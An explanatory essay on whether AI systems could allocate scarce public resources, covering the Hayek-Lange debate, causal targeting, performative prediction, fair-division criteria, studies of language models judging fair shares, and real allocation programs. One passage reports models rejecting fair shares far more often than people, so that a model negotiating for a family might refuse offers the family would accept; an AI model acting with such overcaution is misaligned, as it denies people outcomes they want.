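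The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that computers had made the task much simpler. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before electronics.

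In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody has all the numbers needed to solve the equations for allocating resources. He pointed to "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics lose much of this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A council's database may list a vacant two-bedroom flat on the fourth floor, while the local housing officer knows that the lift keeps breaking down and that the next tenant on the list can't manage stairs.

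Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. The tin goes to sensible uses without anyone needing to understand the tin market, which suggests that good allocation doesn't always require understanding. But prices respond only to people who can pay. A family behind with its rent can't bid for the help it needs, so a council that wants to allocate help by need has to find another way to learn what people need.

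Hayek's followers think that AI changes nothing essential in his case against central planning. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who say that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) argues that planners who abolish the market also lose its entrepreneurs, whose initiative no AI system or social planning can recreate. DBx (2026), a writer at the blog Cafe Hayek, says that even an AI company, Thinking Machines, has cited Hayek against central planning, and that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. This comparison overlooks the fact that AI, unlike an abacus, can read a housing officer's notes.

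Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, build the opposite case on this ability to turn unwritten local knowledge into data. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. If a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood can't leave her head, the firm does better when she controls the café, because she then has more reason to keep learning what her customers like. If AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, central control is sure to be better when

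λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get on her own. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%. With N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same α, central control is justified only if λ exceeds about 2.4 when headquarters can follow 50 of them, but that threshold falls to 1.2 when it can follow them all. AI that processes more information therefore makes central control easier to justify. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that firms were already moving this way in the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They accept that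 local people may keep an advantage in rare cases, in turbulent times, and where tastes are unusual.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that the effect runs in only one direction. Much of a chain's unwritten knowledge, about marketing and supplies for example, is at headquarters, so he thinks AI could equally help a café owner leave the chain and manage alone. He also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of a firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right, because a café chain can judge its success by its profits, which depend on market prices, while the council has no comparable figure for whether it put the right families on its scheme.

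*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) supports Hayek's position with an argument about training data. A planning model would learn what people want from records of choices they made when money was limited, and those records come from markets. People may not know what they would give up for something until they have to choose. The paper presents this as an argument, not a proof, and says that a way to get people to reveal their preferences without real constraints would refute it. Language models also learn from complaints, medical advice and novels, so their evidence is broader than the argument suggests. But such text is full of wishes that people expressed without having to give anything up, so it is a poor guide to which wishes matter more.

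A simulation shows how hard it is to test the two sides fairly. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. Each was scored on a combined measure of losses that included unmet need, inequality and corruption. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 and 0.31 for the markets. But Fernández Salguero explains that the design favoured the planner. The planner had data on how much each industry needed from every other, which the market firms didn't use, and the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. There were also only 140 firms, and in a typical economy about 41% of the industries had none. He concludes that the result doesn't show that planning is better.

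A council doesn't have to settle the whole debate, since it isn't proposing to abolish markets. It can also leave the information with the people who have it and centralise only the calculation. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives elections and sealed-bid auctions as examples, in which people report their own preferences and a central body works out the result. An AI system could do something similar by interviewing every applicant at length, which no housing office has the staff to do. It would then know far more than the database contains, but it would still miss anything applicants didn't think to mention or weren't willing to disclose.

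### Who is worst off and whom help would benefit

Even complete information about every household's present situation doesn't show what a place on the scheme would do for it. Suppose that tenants who are many months behind with the rent have a 60% chance of losing their homes, and that a place reduces this to 55%, because most of their landlords have already gone to court. Tenants who have just lost a wage have a 30% chance, and a place reduces it to 10%. If there are at least 100 households of each kind, giving all the places to the tenants in long-term arrears prevents

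100 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 5 evictions,

and giving them all to the tenants who have lost a wage prevents

100 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 20.

A program that predicts eviction perfectly would correctly rank the tenants in long-term arrears as most at risk. But a council that used this ranking to try to prevent as many evictions as possible would fail to prevent 15 that it could have prevented.

Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first decision requires only a forecast, because the person already knows what umbrellas do. The second also requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. The council's decision is closer to the second, because the council doesn't know in advance how well its scheme works for different tenants.

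Past records can mislead it badly about this. Imagine that caseworkers used to give most places to the people in greatest danger, so that of 100 households they helped, 80 were in long-term arrears and 20 had lost a wage. Of another 100 that they didn't help, the numbers were the other way round. The expected evictions are then

helped: 80 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.10 = 46

not helped: 20 × 0.60 + 80 × 0.30 = 36.

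The scheme seems to increase evictions, although it reduces them for both kinds of tenant. An adviser can correct for this if the records include the length of the arrears. If the caseworkers relied on something they never wrote down, such as how frightened a tenant sounded, more records of the same kind won't help.

The usual remedy is an experiment in which the council draws lots among similar households. Those that miss out show roughly what would have happened to the others without a place. By a standard calculation, about 60 households with a place and 60 without would usually be enough to detect the fall from 30% to 10%, but detecting the fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 of each. A council with a small scheme may therefore never find out whether it helps the tenants in most danger.

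Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess ran a much larger experiment, testing reminders to renew financial aid applications on more than 53,000 college students (*Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, 2023). Targeting the students who seemed least likely to renew was a bad policy, and targeting those in the middle range worked best. Other kinds of help may well follow a different pattern, so someone has to check each one.

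### How people respond to a rule

An experiment on 100 households also has a limit, because people may behave differently once the council turns the findings into a public rule. Suppose the council decides to offer help to anyone with three months' arrears. Some tenants who owe two months' rent may skip a third payment, and some landlords may put off agreeing to a repayment plan. Three months' arrears could then become a less reliable sign of serious trouble, because some tenants would have reached that point only because of the rule.

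The economist Robert Lucas made this a general objection to economic forecasting in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting higher prices. But when workers and firms come to expect inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and the jobs don't last. The old figures were an accurate record of how people behaved under the old policy, but predicting what they would do under a new one required understanding what they were trying to achieve and what they expected.

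Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. Write θ for a program's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people have reacted to a program with those settings. The settings θ* are stable if they

minimise the average error on cases drawn from D(θ*).

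In other words, the program is the best available predictor of the situation that it has itself helped to create.

For example, a council might hire staff according to a forecast of how many people will apply for help. More staff means shorter queues, and these attract more applicants, so that

applications = 200 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the council forecasts 200 applications, it gets 300. If it forecasts 300 the next year, it gets 350, and repeating this each year brings the numbers closer to 400. A forecast of 400 is right every time. The forecasting program then has a perfect record, but it may contain nothing that represents the effect of its forecasts on the queue, and its record would end if the council stopped hiring to match its forecasts. The perfect record also doesn't show that 400 is a good number of applications. If each extra forecast application brought in 1.5 more applications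 instead of 0.5, the numbers would go from 200 to 500 to 950 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles when people's reactions are weak enough, given certain conditions on how the program's errors are measured.

Lange saw a similar problem with investment. He wrote that present prices are a poor guide to whether a country should build a television industry, because people want television sets only once the industry exists. He concluded that planners should rely on their judgement of economic policy for such decisions. That was a large concession from someone who thought a computer could do what the market does, since planners would have to predict conditions for which they had no data.

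Not every reaction defeats the purpose of a rule. If the council gives priority to tenants who have seen a debt adviser, more of them will see one, and some will get out of debt. A good adviser on allocation has to anticipate the likely reactions, which is a what-if question about people. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about how people get round rules, and it may be better at listing the possibilities than a busy official. Predicting how many tenants in a particular town will do each thing is harder. Even Fernández Salguero's simulation, which included penalties for false reports, tested only one kind of exaggeration. Lying brought no advantage in that test, but as he says, this doesn't show what would happen if people lied in other ways or agreed on a story together.

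### What the division is for

Suppose the council now knows exactly what every option would lead to. It still has to choose among the results. Lange admitted that a planner must set an objective, such as the fastest growth in national income, before the computer has anything to maximise. For shared resources there are many candidates. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, define three that researchers on fair division often use:

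- A division is **envy-free** if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own.
- It is **proportional** if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, as that person values things.
- It meets the **maximin share** if each person gets at least as much as they could guarantee by dividing everything into n piles themselves and then taking the pile they like least.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) shows how far apart different aims can be, using an example with two people and three goods that can't be split. Suppose the people are two neighbourhoods and the goods are a clinic, a library and a bus link. Each neighbourhood has 100 points to spread over the three.

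| | Clinic | Library | Bus link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Southside | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Three common aims then recommend three different divisions.

| Aim | Northside gets | Southside gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | Clinic and bus link | Library | 80 and 40 |
| Equal benefit | Bus link | Clinic | 35 and 35 |
| Best result for the worse-off side | Clinic | Library and bus link | 45 and 65 |

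The equal division wastes the library, and both neighbourhoods would be better off under either of the other divisions. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Someone who cares about equality can reply that it isn't the only thing that matters, but then has to say how much benefit is worth giving up for it.

The formal criteria don't settle the matter either. There are eight ways to hand out all three facilities, and none of them gives both neighbourhoods the 50 points that proportionality requires. None is envy-free, because the two conditions are equivalent when there are only two sides and everything is handed out. The maximin share is less demanding. Northside could guarantee itself 45 by putting the clinic in one pile and the rest in the other, and Southside could guarantee itself 40 by doing the same with the library. Exactly two of the eight divisions give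 each side at least its guaranteed share. One is the best division for total benefit and the other is the best for the worse-off side. The criterion rules out six bad answers but doesn't help choose between these two, which is the disagreement that matters. With a single flat and two families it rules out nothing, because one of the two piles is always empty, so the guaranteed share is zero.

Comparing points between the two sides requires a further judgement. Envy-freeness, proportionality and the maximin share avoid it because they compare each side's share only with that side's own view of the alternatives. But adding up the total or identifying the worse-off side means deciding that a point in Northside is worth the same as a point in Southside. If Southside is much poorer and its needs are twice as urgent, its points should perhaps count double. Giving Southside everything would then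 produce the highest total, while the other two aims would both favour the division that was worth 80 and 40, which would now be worth 80 to each side. The survey answers don't show whether to double Southside's points. Hayek described this part of the problem as "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", but here the individuals have given only their own side's valuations.

Han and colleagues also note that their criteria leave out need and merit, which usually matter to people when they allocate housing or care. The same issue arises with the council's 100 places. Giving them to the tenants who have lost a wage saves four times as many homes as giving them to the tenants in greatest danger, but a council could reasonably hold that those in greatest danger have the strongest claim. To give that group every place, it would have to value preventing one of their evictions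 more than four times as highly as preventing one among the tenants who have lost a wage. An adviser that understands the aims can work out that figure and explain what it implies, but it can't determine from the data whether four is too much.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Some people judge such questions better than others, and perhaps one day a machine will judge them better than any person. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), denies that better judgment would entitle anyone to rule. He replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should have an operation, but she can't force him to have it.

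Estlund objects to the step from expertise to authority, not to the idea that political questions have right answers or that some people are better at finding them. In his view, power over people needs a justification that everyone among them with a reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Even a group chosen for its education might share biases that nobody has detected. He still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If a procedure only had to be fair, the council could toss a coin, so he requires democracy to do better than chance.

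Jason Brennan replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that this puts the burden in the wrong place. Suppose a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence. Hardly anyone would say that he has to accept the verdict because the jurors were ordinary citizens. Brennan thinks people have a similar right not to be subject to important political decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He only needs to claim that incompetence can take away people's right to rule, not that knowledge gives the competent a right to rule. He sees democracy as a tool that we should replace if something else works better.

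One of the systems he discusses would let everyone vote but also ask voters for some personal details and test their political knowledge. Statisticians would use the answers to estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been fully informed. Some people hope an AI adviser could do something similar for a town. The estimate would still depend on who writes the test, and well-informed people may differ from uninformed ones in ways that, like the caseworkers' impressions, nobody has recorded.

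Brennan's argument is strongest where competence is easy to recognise. A council that ignored good evidence about which tenants its scheme helps would fail them much as the jury failed the defendant. The choice between Northside and Southside is different, because two people can agree on every fact, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about which to choose. If it is wrong for incompetent decision-makers to impose decisions on people, the same principle applies to AI systems. Someone has to show that a system is competent at *these* decisions before it makes any, and a high score on other tasks doesn't show that.

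Estlund's objection would remain even after such a demonstration, because it doesn't depend on what the centre knows. Hayek, by contrast, wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot because that person knew things the centre didn't, so his reason would disappear if an AI system could gather all of that knowledge.

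## How AI systems have done at allocating resources

The evidence on whether AI systems allocate resources well comes from two kinds of program. Researchers have given language models hypothetical problems about dividing resources and compared the answers with people's. Hospitals, aid programmes and governments have used computer programs for real allocation decisions, but most of those programs were far simpler than a language model, often just a formula with a few dozen inputs. Their successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about language models.

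### Judging whether a share is fair

Suppose you and three other pirates find ten items of treasure, which you value at $236 in all. You receive a trophy worth $43 to you and a jacket worth $30, and the others split the rest. Is your share acceptable? Your $73 is more than a quarter of the total ($59), but one of the others may have done better.

Han and colleagues put questions like this to seven language models and compared the answers with those of 150 people from an earlier study. For each person, every model answered the same ten questions in the same order, which gave about 1,500 answers per model. Some questions showed only the respondent's own share, and others showed everyone's. The questions asked either whether the share was acceptable or whether the respondent would like to swap with another pirate. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as accepting the share.

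The models agreed with people 55% to 67% of the time. Each answer either accepts or rejects the share, so a coin toss would agree with people about half the time. But people disagree with one another, which limits how well any model could do. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75% of them. When Han and colleagues compared each model's most common answer with the most common human answer, agreement was higher, between 60% and 82%.

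Stronger models didn't do better. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, had the highest agreement, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, reached 61%. The table shows how often people and four of the models accepted a share. Its second and third columns exclude very small and very large shares.

| | Agreement with people | Accepts, seeing only own share | Accepts, seeing all shares | Accepts when asked if it is acceptable | Accepts when offered a swap |
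|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 67% | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

The wording affected people at least as much as it affected the models. Offering a swap instead of asking whether the share was acceptable cut people's acceptance from 73% to 31%. Most models' acceptance also fell, though DeepSeek-R1's rose. A more striking difference is that people accepted at least 80% of the middling shares, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted no more than a third. Han and colleagues point out that a stricter rule isn't safer, because an exactly fair division often doesn't exist. A model negotiating for a family might turn down an offer that the family would gladly have taken.

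When a swap would have benefited both sides, the models accepted it more than 80% of the time and people accepted it less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people accepted swaps that left them worse off and helped another pirate, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues also classified the reasons three of the models gave. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models tended to compare it with a quarter of the total or with the other shares, but when offered a swap, they mostly wrote about their own gain. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but the models' answers also changed with the wording. Two officials who describe the same case to a model in different words may therefore, without knowing it, get advice based on different standards.

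Training on the human answers didn't solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions by giving the most common human answer, whether or not the share was fair, and the accuracy of another model, Gemma 3, fell by more than 40% on the swap questions. The set of human answers was small, so this is weak evidence against such training in general. But a model that perfectly imitated the most common answer would still hide how much people disagree, which a council needs to know when it faces a contested decision.

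### Dividing things among other people

The models in that study judged their own shares, while an adviser to a council would divide things among others. Hosseini and Khanna tested this role with four models from 2024. They took ten problems from a 2007 study in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had asked people for the fairest division, and gave each problem to each model 100 times. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money. The people value the items like this:

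| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets the first item, B the second and C the third, the items are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving all the money to B then leaves everyone with 45. About 55% of the people in the 2007 study proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never.

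The equal division can be criticized because C would still prefer A's item, which is worth 50 to C. Giving the money to C instead removes the envy but leaves B with 40 and C with 50. Avoiding envy is a reasonable standard and could have explained the models' choices, but only Gemini ever proposed the envy-free division, 4% of the time, compared with about 13% of people.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna offered a short list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o then chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it. When the models had to produce a division themselves, their explanations suggest that they gave each good in turn to someone who valued it highly, which seldom leads to equality. The explanations also contained wrong comparisons and misused definitions.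 Even when the prompt told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it minimised inequality only about 17% of the time.

GPT-4o could apparently recognise an equal division without being able to find one, like the model that could define a rhyme scheme but couldn't write in one. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so they may no longer have this weakness. But GPT-5.6-Terra's answers about treasure suggest that better arithmetic hasn't brought models closer to people's judgements of fairness.

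### How people decide who should get a kidney

Some researchers have tried to learn people's values from their choices and build them into a program. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) did this for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. The researchers asked people online to choose between imaginary patients, turned the choices into weights, and used the weights in a simulated exchange. They presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using those weights on real patients. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), replaced the single set of weights with a range of preferences and sampled from it when making matches, so that one average view didn't decide every case.

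In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues studied how people decide who should get a transplant. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, asked which facts about a patient should matter, and had them choose between two patients at a time while explaining their reasons. The patients differed in features such as years of life the transplant would add, number of dependants, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

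Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple scoring model can't represent. Such a model adds up points, perhaps one for each year on the waiting list, so the second year counts as much as the sixth. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and several treated waiting time as important only when it reached that range. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many.

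They also disagreed about the cases, splitting 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on the two comparisons that everyone saw. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six said they lacked confidence in their judgements.

Programmers could easily build the thresholds into a more flexible model. It is harder to say which of a person's opinions the model should learn if she changes her mind after talking it through, or what it should do when she isn't sure. The accounts people give of their reasoning in interviews can also be wrong, as the shoppers' accounts of the stockings were. And twenty people are too few to show how common these patterns are.

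### A learned policy for a common resource

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Raphael Koster and colleagues used a program to search for a way of sharing out a common resource that would keep people contributing to it. The program wasn't meant to imitate anyone's idea of fairness.

In one game, a planner repeatedly divides a pool among four players, who can keep what they get or return some of it. Whatever they return grows, but the pool shrinks if they keep too much. If every 10 units returned become 14, for example, players must return about 71% of what they receive to keep the pool the same size. A planner that gives everyone equal shares rewards players who return nothing, but one that gives only to past contributors can permanently exclude players.

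Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to play as people do, then used them to train a planner, by trial and error, to maximise only the players' total return. In games with real people, the planner produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the standard rules did. It gave more when the pool was full and temporarily cut off players who kept everything. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could follow, which players liked better.

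This is among the most encouraging results on AI and shared resources, partly because people got a rule they could read and use without the program. But the planner wasn't a language model, and the game had one resource, four players and a single number to maximise. The planner could also practise thousands of times on artificial players that simulated how people would respond, whereas a housing office has no realistic simulation of its tenants on which to test a new policy that way.

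### Formulas in hospitals

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial program to pick patients for extra care, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program was a statistical model that used patients' past diagnoses, treatments, medicines and bills, but not their race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

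The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to score above that level, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above it, rather than 17.7%.

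The researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The repair was simple once somebody had asked what the number measured. More data on costs wouldn't have helped, because the program already predicted costs as its designers intended, and their mistake was choosing cost as the target.

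The British liver score made a subtler mistake. Since 2018 a formula with 28 inputs about patients and donors has helped decide who is offered a liver from most deceased donors. It estimates how long each patient would live with the liver and without it, and ranks patients by the difference. That is the right kind of comparison, since it looks at what help would achieve and not just at who is sickest. The formula only counts the first five years, however. Suppose a young patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient 1 year without and 8 with. The true gains are 27 years and 7 years, but the formula sees

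young patient: 5 − 3 = 2 years

older patient: 5 − 1 = 4 years

and puts the older patient first. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could hardly score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

Arvind Narayanan and colleagues discussed another strange result in a 2024 essay about the scheme. Other things being equal, the formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer than patients without it. It therefore calculated that they would benefit less from a transplant, and early versions rarely offered them livers. A doctor would recognise at once that cancer doesn't prolong life, but nothing in the formula could reveal the mistake, and patients had no easy way to find out why they were never chosen. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, reported fewer deaths on the waiting list after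 it began. Total deaths can fall even when a scheme is seriously unfair to one group, so the total alone won't reveal the unfairness.

Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, describe two failures during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, Stanford's hospital system used a formula to distribute its first vaccines among staff. The formula gave priority to older employees but did not account for contact with COVID-19 patients, so it favoured administrators and doctors working from home over the junior doctors on the wards, who protested.

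In Bavaria, a program ranked people for vaccination by age. To include younger people at high risk, such as medical staff, it gave each of them a random age between 80 and 100, while people in their eighties kept their real ages. If the program drew whole numbers, 20 of the 21 possible values were above 80, so a younger person had about a 95% chance of outranking an 80-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and officials had to contact them by hand. Working through one example with an 80-year-old and a nurse would have revealed the error. Both of these programs were short rules that people had written without checking the consequences, and neither had learned anything from data.

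### Programs that did better than the alternative

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no list of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers surveyed a few thousand people about their living standards, trained a statistical model to predict these from mobile-phone use, and applied it to other subscribers in the poorest districts. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic options the government had considered.

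The phone method would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more people than a full register of households, but Togo had no such register and couldn't build one in the middle of a pandemic. The method also missed people without phones, and it could go wrong if people learned which habits made them look poor. The researchers compared it with what the government could otherwise have done, and by that standard it was a success as an emergency measure.

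Kidney exchange is a longer-running success. If Ann can't donate to her husband and Bill can't donate to his sister, Ann's kidney may suit Bill's sister and Bill's may suit Ann's husband. With hundreds of pairs, there are too many combinations for a coordinator to search, but programs can find the sets of swaps that help the most patients. In the United States, such exchanges lead to more than a thousand transplants a year. People decide what makes one set of swaps better than another. The program can then calculate the best set without understanding kidneys or why a transplant matters, and anyone can check the result.

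### Language models in government

In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, built a tool that used a language model to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers. Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky of ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June. The tool sent the text of each contract to a general-purpose OpenAI model, with instructions to label the contract "munchable" if the work was far removed from patient care or if the department's own staff could do it. It labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

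The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out the description of the work. The model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. It also had no information about the department's staff or their skills, so it couldn't determine which work they could take over. Experts who looked at the instructions told ProPublica that the model lacked the knowledge of the department's services needed for such judgements.

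By the time of the report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Lavingia said he was sure mistakes had been made, and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

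A more recent model would make fewer mistakes about prices and could read whole contracts, but it still couldn't learn from a contract whether a hospital has a technician who can repair the machine, the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The instructions also required a label, when the useful question was what would happen to patients if the contract ended. The case is therefore better evidence about how carelessly people can use a language model than about what the best ones can do.

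In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a virtual assistant based on a language model, as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella, which the state's information agency had developed with Microsoft, had been helping citizens obtain official documents online since the start of the year. Rama said it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The government didn't explain at the time how people would supervise Diella or stop anyone from manipulating it.

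An assistant that can guide someone to the right form may not be able to compare bids for a motorway. Officials still write the tender requirements and choose the information the software receives, so corrupt ones can favour a company at either stage, even though the software can't take a bribe. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the head and deputy head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicion concerned the officials, not the software, but software is no more independent than the agency that runs it. To judge Rama's claim, one would need to know which decisions Diella influenced and whether the resulting contracts were cheaper or better than earlier ones.

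### Whether people accept such decisions

Surveys give contradictory answers about whether people want AI to allocate resources, largely because they compare AI with different alternatives and put people in different roles. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 4,378 American parents about a school district that couldn't afford a tutor for every struggling pupil. The district was considering a program that predicted which pupils would have to repeat a year, and each parent compared this program with one other method. Of the parents who compared it with a lottery, 81% thought the program was fairer. Smaller majorities, between 54% and 61%, thought it was fairer than a simple rule, school counsellors' judgement or parents' requests.

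Views varied widely around these averages. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the program was fairer than letting parents request a tutor, compared with 40% of those with at most a high school education. The figures were 62% for liberals and 32% for conservatives. The education gap was the opposite of what Johnson and Zhang had expected. Earlier research suggested that requests and counsellors both favour better-off families, so they had expected less educated parents to distrust them.

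They then told the parents that the program had failed to recommend pupils who changed schools often, because it lacked their records, and that many of these pupils came from poorer families. Most of the parents who had called the program fairer now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes and little education. The survey took place in November 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and described a simple predictive program, so parents might answer differently about a language model.

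Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) found in *On Preferring People to Algorithms* that strong majorities in all six countries they surveyed preferred human decision-makers. Their ten scenarios typically involved serious risks, and respondents chose only between a human and an algorithm. Telling respondents about both the human's expertise and the algorithm's data reduced the majority by about 8 percentage points. Someone who generally prefers human decision-makers could still prefer a program to a lottery.

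*Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested whether people would rather have a human or an algorithm redistribute their own earnings. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, and a human stranger or an algorithm then redistributed the earnings between pairs of participants. More than 60% preferred the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had expected this preference to depend on whether the human might be biased, so they told some of the human deciders which painting each participant liked, which gave them a group to favour. This did not affect participants' preference for the algorithm. In other experiments on scarce resources, reminding people of human bias was enough to reverse a preference for human deciders, so the role of bias remains unclear.

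After seeing the results, participants were slightly *more* satisfied with human decisions, even when the division was the same. They could tolerate a division based on a principle of fairness they didn't share, such as equal shares or rewards for effort, but they disliked divisions that fitted no such principle the most. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on a model whose standard of fairness changes with the wording of the question.

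People who have to make a decision themselves seem especially willing to hand it to a machine. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants could choose between a $5 donation to provide a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation to provide vitamin A for seven, or they could pass the choice on. Those who could pass it to an AI did so significantly more often than those who could pass it to another person, although the researchers told them nothing about how the AI decided or how good it was. Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as a way of justifying the wish to avoid responsibility.

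The evidence suggests that people conditionally support using AI to allocate organs. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, and most found using AI to allocate livers acceptable. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, some because they distrusted their own biases. One was a parent who might favour patients with children. But 17 wanted caution and substantial human supervision.

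Acceptance also depends on who gets the resource. Lünich and Kieslich told 1,602 people in Germany that either teachers or prisoners would have priority for vaccination, and that either people or an algorithm had made the decision. Respondents thought the decision less legitimate when it favoured the group they didn't want to put first, and this effect didn't depend on whether people or an algorithm had decided. A poor system could therefore look trustworthy for a while if its decisions were popular, and a sound one could lose support by giving priority to people the public dislikes.

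People who receive benefits may see the use of AI in welfare decisions differently from people who don't. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on welfare systems, including the UK's Universal Credit, in which each group misjudged the other's attitude, even when accurate guesses earned money. Non-recipients were worse at this and tended to overestimate how willing recipients would be to accept more mistakes in return for faster payments. A councillor who has never claimed a benefit is therefore likely to underestimate how much claimants would mind the mistakes. The more people resented the use of AI in these decisions, the less they trusted the government that used it.

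## What oversight of AI allocation advice has to do

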